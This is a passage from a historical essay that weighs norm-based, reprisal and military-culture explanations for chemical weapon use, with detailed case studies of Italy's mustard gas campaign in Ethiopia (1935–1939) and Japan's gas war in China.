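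The argument also fits the case of China poorly. Japan had spent decades winning recognition from Western governments as a civilised power, and China, unlike Japan, had joined the Protocol. Japanese officers may well have looked down on the Chinese, but Price's argument about Europeans and their colonies does not show that they did, or that this decided when they used gas.

### Concealment, excuses and hesitation

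Price's account is easier to test by how attackers behaved than by whom they attacked. People who break a rule they accept, or know others accept, tend to hide or excuse it, and may hesitate first. If the taboo had some force everywhere, Italy and Japan should have done the same, even though their victims could not retaliate. If it had no force outside the "civilised" world, they should have used gas as openly as artillery.

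Later wars show the pattern Price has in mind. Iraq admitted using gas only in the last year of its war with Iran, and even then it said it supported the general prohibition and claimed a right to defend its territory. After the large gas attack in Syria in 2013, Price (2013) noted in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that both sides in the civil war denied responsibility. He argued that the denials and the outcry had reinforced the norm. On BackStory, he said more generally that those who use gas without admitting it help mark it as aberrant.

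In an article for The American Legion (2013), he argued that violations of a norm will become routine unless somebody upholds it when it is broken. He contrasted President Obama's response to Syria with the Reagan administration's playing down of Iraq's gas attacks. In the Anfal campaign of 1988, Iraq also gassed Kurds within its own borders, who had no gas with which to retaliate. Historians are still studying the reasons for these attacks, now using Iraqi records. A chapter co-written by Palkki (2026), in *Chemical Weapons, COIN, and Coercion*, treats the attacks as a problem of counterinsurgency (COIN) and coercion.

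Defenders of the reprisal view have a good explanation for why attackers concealed their use of gas. Even a government with no scruples would deny using it if an admission might bring sanctions or give the victim's friends a reason to intervene. Secrecy can also keep the victim from preparing. Denial is therefore evidence that the attacker feared somebody's reaction, but not that he felt bound by the norm. This explanation still depends on a norm, however, because outsiders would hardly punish gas more severely than shellfire unless they thought it worse. Their belief that gas is worse adds to the outside punishment the attacker expects, s.

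Better evidence would come from records that the attacker never expected outsiders to see. Fear alone would be hard-pressed to explain why a commander worried in private about whether gas was permissible, or why a government hid its use from its own public when no foreign power was likely to act. Excuses are also informative, especially when they appeal to the rule's own terms, as when Italy called its use of gas a reprisal for Ethiopian crimes.

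According to SIPRI's *Italo Ethiopian war*, Italy appears not to have used chemical weapons until an Ethiopian offensive in December 1935 had blunted the Italian advance and cut some of Italy's communications. Price could read this delay of more than two months as reluctance, but an army that saw no need for gas while it was winning would also have waited.

Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, argues that people who sincerely hold a weapons taboo may still be ready to violate it when it conflicts with another norm. He draws on psychological research into how people trade off values they regard as protected, and applies it to General Marshall's 1945 proposal to use gas against the Japanese. The competing norm in that case was probably the duty to save American soldiers, who were dying in large numbers on Okinawa. If Dolan is right, a leader's willingness to use gas does not prove that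 he had no scruples about it. His argument also makes Price's account less precise, because almost any wartime government can claim a duty to save its own soldiers.

Those who attribute the restraint to fear of reprisal can explain why gas was singled out by citing Schelling's point that "no gas" was an easy limit for both sides to recognise, whatever accidents had made it so. Price and Tannenwald could accept nearly all of this, but they would expect the rule to restrain states to some extent even without a threat of retaliation.

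### Three limits, two of which failed

*Cooperation under Fire* (Legro 1995) compares submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of gas. Governments had discussed limits on all three before the Second World War, but only the limit on gas held during it. Legro devotes a chapter to each kind of warfare and draws on German, British, American and Soviet documents. The comparison is useful because the countries, the war and most of the leaders are the same in all three cases.

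The submarine rule was the most detailed. The London Protocol of 1936, which Germany had accepted, required a submarine to get a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking it. On the first day of war between Britain and Germany, a German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia* without warning, against its orders, and the German navy dropped its remaining restrictions over the following months. Bombing had no comparable treaty, because governments never adopted the rules a commission of jurists drafted in 1923. Yet the British and German air forces largely avoided bombing each other's cities until 1940. British bombers began attacking industry in the Ruhr that May, and the German air force shifted its attacks to London in September.

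Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, argues that scholars need to do more than show that norms have some effect. He proposes judging a norm's strength in advance, by how specific it is, how long it has lasted and how widely governments endorse it, and then checking whether stronger norms produce more restraint. This is a stricter test than Price applies in his history. By these measures the submarine rule should have lasted longest, but it was the first to break down.

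Legro's own explanation is organisational culture, meaning a military service's beliefs and customs about how to wage war. These shape what the service trains for and buys, how it interprets the enemy's moves, and what it advises political leaders to do in a crisis. Germany abandoned the submarine rule before Britain did. Its submarine arm had prepared for a war on trade, while the British navy thought of submarines mainly as support for its battle fleet. Britain moved to strategic bombing first because its air force had built its identity around bombing the enemy's homeland, and the German air force gave more weight to supporting the army. No powerful service in either country had built its way of fighting around gas, and neither country started a gas war.

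Legro's account explains which side broke each limit, something a treaty or a balance of weapon stocks cannot easily do. It also overlaps with Brown's finding that officers had little interest in gas. But Brown concentrated on gas and its practical burdens, while Legro argues that military services can cling to or neglect a method of war for reasons that have little to do with its merits.

The reprisal view can also explain this pattern. Britain depended on imported food and fuel, but the British blockade had already cut off most of Germany's overseas trade, so Germany had little to lose from retaliation by British submarines, and L in the inequality was small. Britain had almost no way to strike Germany except bombing after France fell in June 1940, which made g large. This defence is reasonable, but its supporters chose the values after they knew the outcome, whereas Legro can cite plans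 and training manuals from before the war.

Military culture may itself come partly from fear of retaliation. Officers may neglect gas because they expect the enemy to reply with it and cancel whatever they gain, and that neglect may then become habit. Comparing Germany with Britain cannot separate culture from fear, since each could retaliate. *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000) allows for both explanations. The essay's published summary attributes Germany's declining interest in gas to early victories with conventional weapons and shortages of raw materials, and adds that fear of Allied retaliation "significantly influenced at least the armed forces".

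Habit also seems to have weakened as the war went on. *Preparing for Poison Warfare* (2017), a study of Britain's chemical weapons programme, finds that Allied forces came closer to a full-scale gas attack, in several theatres, than most scholars have acknowledged. It suggests that unpreparedness like that of 1939 and 1940 was no longer enough to hold them back. Legro's explanation is therefore more convincing for the first years of the war than for 1944 and 1945, when Churchill and Marshall, neither bound by a service's dislike of gas, were asking to use it.

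### What military habit predicts

If Legro is right, the use of gas against a defenceless opponent should depend more on the attacker's army than on the victim. An army with gas units, manuals, stocks and officers who have made careers in gas warfare should use gas wherever its doctrine calls for it and treat it as routine. An army without them should be slow to use gas, even against barefoot infantry. In both cases, the enemy's ability to retaliate in kind should make little difference.

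Evidence that Italy or Japan had prepared for gas warfare would not settle much on its own. It is consistent with both Legro's explanation and the reprisal explanation, because no government can use gas without shells, aircraft or trained crews, whatever its motives. In its plainest form, given by HistoryNet, the reprisal explanation of Ethiopia is that the Italians had the gas and knew that Haile Selassie could not hit back in kind. On this view, an army that has the doctrine and stocks to use gas judges whether it is safe to do so by the nature of its opponent.

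The two views can be tested against each other when one army, with the same training and stocks, fights both strong and weak opponents. If habit governs its use of gas, it should use gas against both, allowing for differences in terrain and protective equipment, whereas if fear of reprisal governs, it should use gas only against the weak. The Japanese army is close to such a case, since it fought China for eight years and also fought Soviet, American and British forces. It is a poorer test of Price's "civilised" limit, because the opponents Japan had most reason to fear were mostly Western powers, whose standing as civilised states nobody disputed in the 1930s.

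## Italy in Ethiopia: was gas chosen because Ethiopia could not answer it?

Italy's dictator, Benito Mussolini, had made gas part of his war plan nine months before he invaded Ethiopia. His directive of 30 December 1934 to Marshal Pietro Badoglio, chief of the general staff, set the attack for early October 1935. Mussolini wanted to destroy the Ethiopian army and conquer the whole country, and he asked for "absolute superiority of artillery and gas". The directive, which the historian Aram Mattioli quotes in *Entgrenzte Kriegsgewalt* (2003), badly undermines Italy's later claim that it turned to gas in response to Ethiopian crimes. It is harder to establish why Mussolini felt free to use gas, and historians have had to infer much of the answer from what he and his generals did.

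### Preparing for a gas war

Italian planners had considered gas for a war in Ethiopia as early as 1926, according to Christian Carnevale's *Proteste inascoltate* (2023), a study of Ethiopia's diplomatic protests. The army's chemical service, founded in 1923, had about 200 officers and worked with university scientists, chiefly on mustard gas. Grip and Hart report that the German chemist Hugo Stoltzenberg helped Italy build its mustard gas production. Italy made these preparations openly. In May 1935 Mussolini attended manoeuvres near Rome at which soldiers threw gas grenades, contaminated a stretch of ground and crossed it in protective clothing. Few people knew, however, that the air force had already dropped mustard gas on rebels in Libya.

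The generals expected Ethiopia to be nearly helpless against air attack. In November 1932 Emilio De Bono, who later commanded the invasion, wrote that heavy air raids would spread terror in the capital and panic among troops who had no protection from gas. In March 1935 Badoglio recommended destroying Ethiopia's towns with explosive and fire bombs. He called this the only tactic Ethiopia could not seriously resist, even if it managed to buy a few aircraft. On 9 May the chiefs of staff agreed to use aircraft to spread terror and confirmed that they would use gas.

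The main weapon was the C.500.T bomb, which Italian engineers developed for East Africa early in 1935. They had first tested aircraft spray tanks but gave them up for the bomb after two months. The bomb weighed 280 kilograms and held 212 kilograms of mustard gas. A time fuse set it off about 250 metres above the ground, and the liquid fell as a fine rain over an ellipse 500 to 800 metres long and 100 to 200 metres wide. If all of it reached the ground, each square metre received roughly two to five grams. The air force ordered 4,600 of these bombs and shipped 3,300 to East Africa.

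Italy built two large gas depots, one near Asmara in Eritrea, its colony north of Ethiopia, and one near Mogadishu in Italian Somaliland, to the south-east. By August 1935 both colonies had a section of the chemical service. Italy also stored 100,000 gas masks for the campaign in the highlands. Ethiopia ordered 3,000 masks from Japan, which by Carnevale's account reached the port of Djibouti only after the war. Mattioli writes that the Ethiopian government hurriedly bought some masks for the Imperial Guard, but these gave poor protection against mustard gas, and the rest of the army and civilians had none.

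On 8 May 1935, the day before the chiefs of staff confirmed the use of gas, the Italian ambassador in Paris complained that six British, French and Dutch ships had brought gas to the Ethiopians through Djibouti. The claim was false. Italian pressure nevertheless stopped the French arms deliveries to Ethiopia that a 1930 treaty allowed.

### A stalled offensive and the first attacks

Italy fought for more than eleven weeks before it used gas. United Press and *The Times* reported gas attacks in October, but Carnevale considers these reports false and links the first to a British official's idea of spreading such stories to discourage actual gas attacks. Endaylalu (2018), in *Mustard Gas Massacres and Atrocities Committed by Italy in 1939*, also dates the first attacks to October, but his chronology is unreliable because he lists another gas attack in February 1935, months before the war began.

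The invasion went quickly at first. De Bono's troops took the northern towns of Adwa and Adigrat within days and reached Makale in about forty days. He then stopped to secure his long supply lines, and in mid-November Mussolini, who wanted quick successes to show the public at home, replaced him with Badoglio. Badoglio did not advance either. The Ethiopians attacked in mid-December, and about 40,000 men under Ras Immiru (*ras* is a title for a prince or senior commander) pushed towards Eritrea and drove one Italian division back 60 kilometres. Badoglio asked for more troops and considered pulling his whole force back to the Eritrean border. Carnevale thinks the front was never in danger of collapse, but Badoglio's requests suggest that he was less sure at the time.

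On 22 December Italian aircraft dropped mustard gas on Immiru's men as they crossed the Takkaze River in the north. Carnevale gives a total of 42 C.500.T bombs for the attacks of 22 and 23 December. Immiru described the second morning to the Italian journalist and historian Angelo Del Boca in 1965. He said the aircraft dropped what looked like barrels, which broke open on the ground and in the water and released a colourless liquid. Several hundred men were soon screaming as blisters covered their bare feet, hands and faces, and others who had drunk from the river took hours to die. The victims included farmers watering their herds and people from nearby villages. Italian sources document the attack well, but some details of Immiru's account, given thirty years later, are odd, because the C.500.T normally burst high in the air and mustard gas usually takes hours to raise blisters.

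General Rodolfo Graziani, who commanded the southern front, used gas two days after Badoglio did, in an attack by three bombers on the village of Areri and the cattle and camels around it. He had first asked for permission on 8 September. *Force versus law* lists the reasons Mussolini gave on different dates for allowing gas, and the table shows them alongside the attacks.

| Date | Order or attack | Mussolini's stated reason |
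|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1935 | Mussolini authorises Graziani to use gas | A last resort to overcome enemy resistance |
| 16 December | Mussolini authorises Graziani again | "Supreme reasons of defence" |
| 22–23 December | Badoglio's aircraft attack at the Takkaze | None on record before the attack |
| 24 December | Graziani's aircraft attack Areri | Covered by the earlier orders |
| 28 December | Mussolini authorises Badoglio to use any gas, "even on a vast scale" | The enemy's methods of war |
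| 9 January 1936 | Mussolini again allows gas | "In case of necessity" |

Badoglio therefore seems to have used gas about six days before he had written permission. Mattioli says Mussolini and the high command made the decision together, which is possible if they agreed on it in some other way. The words "even on a vast scale" would also make sense if they extended something Badoglio had already begun. If Carnevale is right that Badoglio acted first, a senior commander thought he could start using gas on his own judgement and have it approved later.

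### How Italy used the gas

Because mustard gas lingers on the ground, it could close a route as well as injure soldiers. Italian aircraft dropped it on fords, mountain passes, narrow valleys and crossroads. The air force called these attacks *azioni di sbarramento C*, or chemical barrier operations. They forced Ethiopian units to make long detours or stay where they were. The method suited the highlands, where steep terrain left few routes. Grip and Hart add that Italy used the gas to guard the flanks of its supply routes and advancing columns.

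Aircraft also bombed troops, forts and camps directly. The heaviest gas attack came in February 1936 at Amba Aradam, a mountain south of Makale where a large Ethiopian army had dug in. Carnevale writes that aircraft dropped more than 100 tonnes of mustard gas on the mountain in five days, the most on any single target. That is probably too high, because by Mattioli's count the air force dropped 423 C.500.T bombs on the entire northern front in February, and these held only about 90 tonnes. Carnevale's figure may include the weight of the bomb casings. Italian artillery also fired 1,367 shells at Amba Aradam over three days, all filled with an arsenic compound.

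Commanders also used gas on water and livestock, to frighten civilians and take away what they lived on. Mattioli singles out Graziani for this. An Italian labourer from Modena, interviewed many years later, remembered a stream that the gas had made undrinkable and what he took to be thousands of dead people along its banks. *The Environmental Impact of Italy's Chemical Weapons Use*, a study of the northern region of Tigray, argues that Italy poisoned the Takkaze and Lake Hashenge systematically. An attack on a ford would contaminate the river even if the pilots did not mean to poison those who drank from it, so contamination alone is not proof of intent. The attacks on herds are clearer evidence, because a herd of camels is not a military target in the way that troops or a river crossing are.

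Scholars disagree about whether Italy sprayed gas from aircraft as well as dropping it in bombs. Haile Selassie told the League of Nations in June 1936 that groups of up to eighteen aircraft had sprayed a deadly rain over soldiers, women, cattle, lakes and fields. Grip and Hart accept that Italy moved from bombs to spray tanks. Mattioli rejects this, as did Giorgio Rochat, a leading Italian military historian, and eventually Del Boca, who had at first believed the Ethiopian accounts. A bomb that burst 250 metres up and released a fine rain could easily have looked like spraying to people on the ground. Mattioli also denies that aircraft dropped mustard gas indiscriminately on towns and crowds, although they hit some small settlements with it.

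The air force kept its gas attacks away from Italian troops to avoid injuring them. According to Carnevale, it used no gas in the final battle near Lake Hashenge in early April because the two armies were too close together. Grip and Hart list gas attacks in that area at the time, and the Ethiopian government reported one at nearby Quoram on 4–7 April. Italian pilots may therefore have used gas behind the fighting or against retreating men.

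Gas helped Italy win, but probably did not decide the war. Grip and Hart think it did much to shift the momentum in Italy's favour and demoralise the Ethiopians. Mattioli agrees that gas caused panic, but believes Italy's aircraft, artillery and numbers would have won the war without it. He counts some 520,000 people on the Italian side in May 1936, including 87,000 colonial soldiers and 100,000 labourers, and cites Rochat's estimate of 250,000 Ethiopian soldiers. By these figures, which differ greatly from Grip and Hart's, Italy was not outnumbered.

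### How much gas and how many casualties

Mattioli estimates, based on research in Italian military archives, that Italy used about 300 tonnes of chemical agents in the main campaign. The air force dropped at least 972 C.500.T bombs on the northern front up to 29 March 1936 and at least 128 on the southern front up to the end of April. These 1,100 bombs held about 233 tonnes of mustard gas. The rest of the 300 tonnes was in smaller mustard gas and phosgene bombs and the arsenic shells.

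Mattioli quotes a much higher bomb count from Alberto Sbacchi, another historian of the occupation, who puts the total for 1935 and 1936 at about 1,600 C.500.T bombs containing 317 tonnes of mustard gas. The two totals of gas are close, but the bomb counts differ by nearly half. The dates may explain part of the difference, since Italy went on dropping between 7 and 38 of these bombs a month until November 1936. But even 38 a month from April to November would add only about 300, which is too few to explain all of it. Mattioli advises some caution about totals taken from Italian military records.

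Grip and Hart cite a 1941 American military intelligence bulletin that lists 4,336 mustard gas bombs and 540 bombs filled with an arsenic irritant. The first figure is higher than the total number of C.500.T bombs Italy had shipped, so if it is correct, it must include many smaller bombs.

Estimates of how many people gas harmed are much weaker. A Soviet handbook of 1962 counts 50,000 Ethiopians killed or injured in the war and attributes 15,000 of these casualties to gas. Its total is far below the Ethiopian government's 1946 figure of 275,000 soldiers and civilians killed between October 1935 and May 1936, so the 30 per cent share is doubtful too. Del Boca thought that gas had killed several thousand people by the end of April 1936, while Haile Selassie told the League that it had killed tens of thousands. Neither army kept reliable statistics, so nobody can say with confidence how many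 died.

### Gas against rebels, 1936–1939

Grip and Hart place the last reported use of gas in April 1936, but the attacks continued for another three years. When Mussolini proclaimed an empire on 9 May 1936, his army held only the main towns, and resistance grew as it moved into the rest of the country, as Matteo Dominioni explains in *Etiopia 11 aprile 1939*. By Mattioli's count, the air force had dropped about 350 more C.500.T bombs and 200 arsenic bombs on resistance fighters by the summer of 1939. Gas could reach people in caves and broken country, where soldiers pursuing them would have suffered losses.

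In the spring of 1939 Italian troops surrounded a large group of fighters, with women and children among them, in a cave at Zeret in the central highlands. Endaylalu describes a twelve-day siege in which cannon fire failed to break the defence and aircraft could not get gas into the cave. The soldiers then emptied a C.500.T bomb into twelve barrels, lowered them to the entrance on electric wire and fired on the entrance with artillery and machine guns. Sergeant Major Boaglio, whose memoirs Dominioni found, recorded the operation and his own orders to climb down the cliff at night.

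Endaylalu puts the dead at more than 5,500, relying partly on interviews with survivors, their descendants and local elders. Simoncelli and Lemmi also write of thousands of dead in *In 1939, the Italians used mustard gas to massacre fleeing Ethiopians*, and report human bones and spent shells at the site. The exact figure is uncertain after almost eighty years. Endaylalu also says Badoglio approved the gas, but Badoglio no longer governed Ethiopia in 1939. There is no doubt that Italian soldiers gassed the cave, because Boaglio, who left an account of the attack, was one of the men who carried it out.

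### Did Italy use gas because Ethiopia could not reply?

Several undisputed facts support the view that Italy chose gas because Ethiopia could not reply in kind. Ethiopia had no gas, Italy knew it would have overwhelming superiority, and no ally promised to retaliate for Ethiopia as Churchill later did for the Soviet Union. Mattioli lists the absence of Ethiopian chemical retaliation among five conditions that made the attacks easier. The others are the leaders' will to escalate, the indifference of the League and the Western powers, the distance between bomber crews and their victims, and racism.

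This list is a historian's inference. In the orders and letters that Mattioli and Carnevale quote, no one gives Ethiopia's inability to retaliate in kind as a reason for using gas. De Bono wrote about troops without protection, but that concerns how well gas would work. Badoglio wrote about an enemy with hardly any aircraft, but he had explosive and incendiary bombs in mind. The omission is weak evidence either way, since planners seldom write down a danger that plainly does not exist.

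On 8 May 1935 Italy complained that ships had brought gas to Ethiopia, and the next day its chiefs of staff confirmed their own gas plans. If the government believed the complaint, the chiefs did so despite a possible reply in kind, which would count against the view that Italy chose gas because it had no reprisal to fear. More probably, nobody in charge believed the story, and its purpose was to stop arms deliveries. In that case, it is little evidence of what Italy feared.

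The reprisal view also cannot explain the timing by itself. Ethiopia was as unable to retaliate in October as in December, and Graziani had permission from 27 October but waited eight weeks. By December, however, the Italian offensive had stopped, the Ethiopians were advancing, and Mussolini remembered that Ethiopia had beaten an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Mattioli thinks a second such defeat could easily have brought him down. In the inequality set out earlier, g, the gain from using gas, rose sharply in December while the expected harm from retaliation stayed at zero. If the Ethiopians had had gas, the same emergency might still have tempted Badoglio to use his, but he would have had to weigh what Ethiopian gas would do to his own crowded supply routes.

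### Fear of outsiders

Mussolini worried about foreign opinion. On 1 January 1936, after a raid hit a Swedish field hospital, he told Badoglio to avoid incidents that would turn world opinion against Italy, adding that he personally favoured "hard war". Ethiopia had already protested to the League about gas, and did so again on 6 January. Mussolini then asked Badoglio to suspend the gas attacks. Fulvio Suvich, the under-secretary for foreign affairs, gave him the same advice, to avoid the "inevitable political repercussions".

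The pause was short and incomplete. By 9 January, Mussolini was allowing gas "in case of necessity". Graziani's forces used 1,700 kilograms of gas between 12 and 15 January, in the battle of Ganale Doria, and on the northern front the air force dropped 370 C.500.T bombs over the whole month. Mattioli describes the same pattern later in the war, with attacks stopping for a few days when protests grew loud and resuming as they died down. These pauses are good evidence that s, the outside punishment Mussolini expected, affected his decisions, but poor evidence that he had scruples, because his own words and Suvich's both concern the political consequences.

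His order to spare Addis Ababa fits the same explanation. Foreigners lived in the capital, and Mattioli writes that Mussolini expected an attack on it to cause an outcry and tougher sanctions, which could have made the conquest much harder. But the order ruled out terror bombing of any kind, so it is not evidence that he thought gas worse than explosives. Better evidence comes from Dessie, Harar and several other large towns, which Italian aircraft attacked with explosive and fire bombs but, according to Mattioli, not with gas. He believes Mussolini judged that gassing towns would do more political harm than military good. If so, Mussolini expected foreigners to react more strongly to gas than to fire, as Price and Tannenwald's account of the taboo would predict.

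Italy's secrecy is harder to interpret. The government had shown off its gas troops in May 1935, yet it forbade Italian war correspondents to report gas attacks. ANPI's *La violenza coloniale* (2022), teaching material from the association of former Italian partisans, recounts how the evidence emerged. When Del Boca published his history of the war in 1965, the archives were closed and all his testimony about gas came from Ethiopians. The Italian veterans he interviewed firmly denied seeing any. Some may have been telling the truth, since the air force used gas well away from them. Copies of Mussolini's correspondence with his generals later showed that he had repeatedly ordered the use of gas while keeping it from the public. The Italian government officially admitted using gas only in 1996, through the defence minister, Domenico Corcione.

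Fear of sanctions explains the secrecy during the main campaign, because anything printed in Italy would soon have been known abroad. It explains less after July 1936, when the League lifted its sanctions but Italy still kept quiet about gas attacks on rebels. A supporter of the norm view could say that the government knew its own citizens would be ashamed of the attacks. A simpler explanation is that Mussolini had announced that the war was won and did not want to publicize that he was still bombing rebels.

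### The excuse of Ethiopian atrocities

Italy's main public defence was that it had used gas as a reprisal. Italian diplomats accused the Ethiopians of mutilating prisoners and of firing dum-dum bullets, which expand on impact and which the Hague conference of 1899 had banned. Some of the mutilations certainly happened, and Grip and Hart write that both armies committed atrocities. The accusation about the bullets was more doubtful. Britain, which Italy blamed for supplying them, replied that it had sold none to Ethiopia for over twenty years, apart from about a thousand exported in 1934 for hunting lions.

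The dates count against Italy's claim that gas was a reprisal. Suvich was already citing the bullets on 7 December to defend the bombing of Dessie with ordinary explosives. Heruy, the Ethiopian foreign minister, warned the League on 24 December that Italy might use the accusation to cover violations of its own. Mussolini did not give the enemy's methods as a reason for allowing gas until 28 December, when Italian aircraft had been using it for six days. His earlier reasons were enemy resistance and defence. *Force versus law* calls the reprisal argument "a pure lie", since Italy had planned for gas from the beginning. Ethiopian atrocities may have made officers readier to use gas, but they cannot be why Italy built the depots.

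In April 1936 Mussolini told Pompeo Aloisi, Italy's delegate to the League, to argue both that gas was a response to atrocities and that it only "put the enemy out of action for a few hours". The second claim was false for mustard gas. Mussolini was at least prepared to have his diplomat come close to calling gas humane, which complicates Price and Tannenwald's statement that Italy never tried to justify it that way. Italy's legal argument was that the Geneva Protocol did not forbid gas as a reply to war crimes. Italy thus accepted in public that gas needed an excuse, but the private orders contain no sign that Mussolini or his generals felt bound by the Protocol.

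### Usefulness, race and the germs Italy did not use

Gas was useful against unprotected men in mountain country, which explains much of Italy's use of it without reference to retaliation. Even if Ethiopia had acquired a small stock of gas, it had almost no aircraft to deliver it, and Italy had masks for 100,000 men. Because Ethiopia lacked both gas and masks, we cannot tell from this case how much Italy's choice depended on the military usefulness of gas and how much on Ethiopia's inability to reply in kind.

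Racial contempt is also a plausible motive, but the evidence that it affected this decision is indirect. Mattioli argues that the invaders saw Ethiopians as savages to whom they owed no consideration, and that such views were especially strong in the air force. He bases this on studies of Fascist racism rather than on an order that connects race with gas. Mussolini, at least in his rhetoric, did not treat gas as a weapon only for Africa. In an appeal early in 1936, he warned Europe's students that the League's sanctions could lead to a war in which they would face machine guns and gas themselves.

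Italy also considered germ weapons, which Ethiopia could not have answered in kind either. Carnevale, following Rochat, writes that Mussolini authorised Badoglio to use them in February 1936 and that Badoglio firmly refused because nobody could predict the effects. According to Mattioli, Mussolini himself gave up the idea of spreading cholera, typhus and dysentery, which was in the first plans, partly to protect his own soldiers and partly because of the political damage. The accounts disagree about who held back, but in both the danger of infecting Italian troops is a likely reason and fear of Ethiopian retaliation plays no part. Ethiopia's inability to retaliate was therefore not enough to make Italy use every banned weapon it considered.

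Italy later fought Britain, which could reply in kind. Grip and Hart report that Italy kept chemical stores in Libya, at Benghazi and Tripoli, and that British forces captured 96 drums of suspected mustard gas near Benghazi during the Second World War. Italian commanders in North Africa had gas available but did not use it on the British, even as they lost ground. This is what we would expect if fear of reprisal deterred Italy from using gas. But British soldiers also had masks and training, so gas would have helped Italy much less against them than it had at the Takkaze.

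## Japan's gas war in China, 1937–1945

Japan began its gas war in China more cautiously than Italy, which had started with mustard gas, its most damaging agent. Japan used tear gas in 1937 and a vomiting agent in 1938, and ordered the use of blistering agents in 1939. According to the Chinese account, it was still using gas in May 1945.

The evidence has large gaps because the Japanese government ordered its military records burned on 15 August 1945, before American troops arrived. In 1946 the chemical warfare staff at General MacArthur's headquarters completed the *Intelligence Report on Japanese Chemical Warfare*. It draws heavily on interviews with Japanese officers who feared prosecution, and some of what they said was false. Its most valuable part is a translation of two top secret manuals, from October 1938 and April 1939, on the lessons of using gas in China. The Japanese army wrote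 them to train its own men, so they are good evidence of what it thought gas was for. The writers wanted officers to use more gas and may have exaggerated its successes, although they also described failures.

### The factory on Ōkunoshima

In 1927 the Japanese army chose Ōkunoshima, a small island in the Inland Sea near Hiroshima, as the site for its gas factory, which opened in May 1929. Doglia puts Japan's yearly production of mustard gas at 15 tons in 1936, 125 tons in 1937 and 1,138 tons in 1941. From 1937 a second plant, at Sone on Kyushu, filled shells and bombs with gas from Ōkunoshima. In all, the army made over two million munitions with lethal gas and nearly five million hand grenades with milder agents.

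By Doglia's figures, Japan produced only 2,240 tons of blistering agents in total up to 1945, less than Germany used in ten days at Ypres in 1917. The stock could not have lasted long in a gas war with the United States, but the same amount was much more effective against Chinese troops without masks.

More than 6,800 people worked on the island over the years, including 1,084 boys and girls aged 13 to 16. Protective clothing was scarce and often useless, and gas injured many workers.

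The colour codes followed German practice and were partly meant for secrecy. An order could refer to "special material yellow" without naming mustard gas or lewisite. Brown stood for cyanide gases, white for fumigants, and red for vomiting agents, usually diphenylcyanoarsine, an arsenic compound. The manuals' term for it, "special smoke", also covered tear gas.

### From tear gas to blistering agents

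Japanese troops had used gas before the war with China. In 1930 the garrison in Taiwan, then a Japanese colony, bombed rebels at Wushe with cyanide, phosgene and mustard gas. According to Doglia, the garrison acted on its own and Tokyo never approved the attack. In China the high command kept more control, at least formally.

| Date | Decision | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 | The army ministry allows gas in Manchuria | Riot-control agents only |
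| Summer 1937 | Non-lethal gas comes into wide use in China | The ministry forbids lethal gas |
| By May 1938 | Imperial General Headquarters grants General Hata's request to use gas in central China | Tear gas and sneezing gas |
| 13 May 1939 | Directive 452 orders the use of blistering agents | Campaigns in occupied territory, to study their value |
| July 1940 | The emperor approves gas for the army in southern China | One regional command |
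| July 1941 | The army chief of staff bans gas as troops enter southern Indochina | Applies to that advance |

The 1937 ban on lethal gas is the clearest evidence of what worried the high command at the start of the war. Doglia attributes the ban to fear of international repercussions, the expected outside punishment that the earlier inequality calls s. He dates the regular use of lethal agents from December 1938 to July 1940, and suggests that the League's feeble response to Italy's gas attacks in Ethiopia may have encouraged it. If so, the high command had come to think punishment by other powers unlikely. China was equally unable to retaliate in kind before and after the change, so this inability cannot explain the timing.

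The text of Directive 452 comes from microfilmed army documents that the newspaper *Asahi shinbun* reported on in 1994. Historians could not find the original in the Tokyo archive that should hold it. Wakabayashi, in *Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, quotes the directive's instruction to "employ special material yellow and study its operational value on campaigns in occupied territory". The limit to occupied territory may have helped the army in two ways. Blistering agents such as yellow contaminate ground that an advancing army needs to cross, so they suited operations against guerrillas better than a rapid advance. Japan could also control who entered occupied areas, which made a trial of the gas easier to hide.

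Japan approved the use of gas in July 1940 but banned it in July 1941 for an advance into French territory, according to Far Outliers' *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), a post on a history blog. According to the post, the ban was probably meant to avoid using gas on Western countries that could retaliate in kind.

The emperor's role is disputed. The Chief Chemical Officer's report concluded that the army chief of staff had authorised the use of gas in China, probably without asking the emperor first. But according to Wakabayashi, directives like number 452 normally went out with the emperor's knowledge and approval, and Doglia is certain that he approved. The officers the Americans questioned may have been protecting him.

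Wakabayashi summarises army documents that the Japanese historians Awaya Kentarō and Yoshimi Yoshiaki studied in the 1980s. According to these documents, Japanese units first used gas in 1937 mainly to test it and to gain experience for an expected war with the Soviet Union. Many field commanders objected because they thought using gas was demeaning and feared that troops would come to depend on it. By the spring of 1938, Chinese resistance had become so strong that units were using gas routinely.

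These objections are better evidence of a norm against using gas than anything in the Italian orders, because nobody raised them to impress foreigners. They could also reflect ordinary professional pride. Either way, they delayed the use of gas by less than a year once the fighting became difficult.

### What gas did for the infantry

Most gas attacks in the two manuals relied on candles, slow-burning canisters that gave off irritant smoke. British analysts in Hong Kong examined one that Chinese troops had captured in September 1938 and found 26 ounces of diphenylcyanoarsine mixed with pumice stone. Infantrymen could carry candles to within a few hundred metres of the enemy and light them upwind. The manuals recommend gas shells for hilltops and surprise attacks, but they warn against scattering shells where guns and ammunition are limited. Because candles needed no gun, a battalion short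 of artillery could still use them to silence a line of machine guns.

A gas attack depended on the weather. Officers measured the wind, which was best at about two or three metres a second, and often lit ordinary smoke candles to see which way the cloud would travel. They then lit the gas candles, and masked infantry advanced close behind the cloud to reach the enemy's trenches before the defenders recovered. The manuals contain repeated complaints about soldiers who were afraid of their own gas and hung back. One unit waited two and a half hours to advance after the gas had silenced the enemy, and missed the chance of a decisive victory.

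The attack on Guzhen, a town on the railway north of the Yangtze, went much better for the Japanese. In May 1938 about 500 Chinese soldiers with five heavy machine guns stopped a Japanese detachment at the river outside the town. The Japanese tested the wind with ordinary smoke at 1.55 p.m., released gas at 2.00 and had captured the town by 2.30. The manual describes them "mopping up" defenders who lay helpless in houses and shelters.

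The largest attack took place near Quwo, in the northern province of Shanxi, on 6 July 1938. The army's 20th Division had gathered 18,000 gas candles for a nine-kilometre front and burned 6,000 to 7,000 of them along five kilometres of it. Its troops advanced about three kilometres under the cloud and lost ten men in taking ten villages. Earlier in the campaign, they had lost between 30 and 100 men for each village. A neighbouring brigade that used no gas met stubborn resistance. This comparison supports the manual's claim that gas saved Japanese lives, but the brigade may have faced a stronger position.

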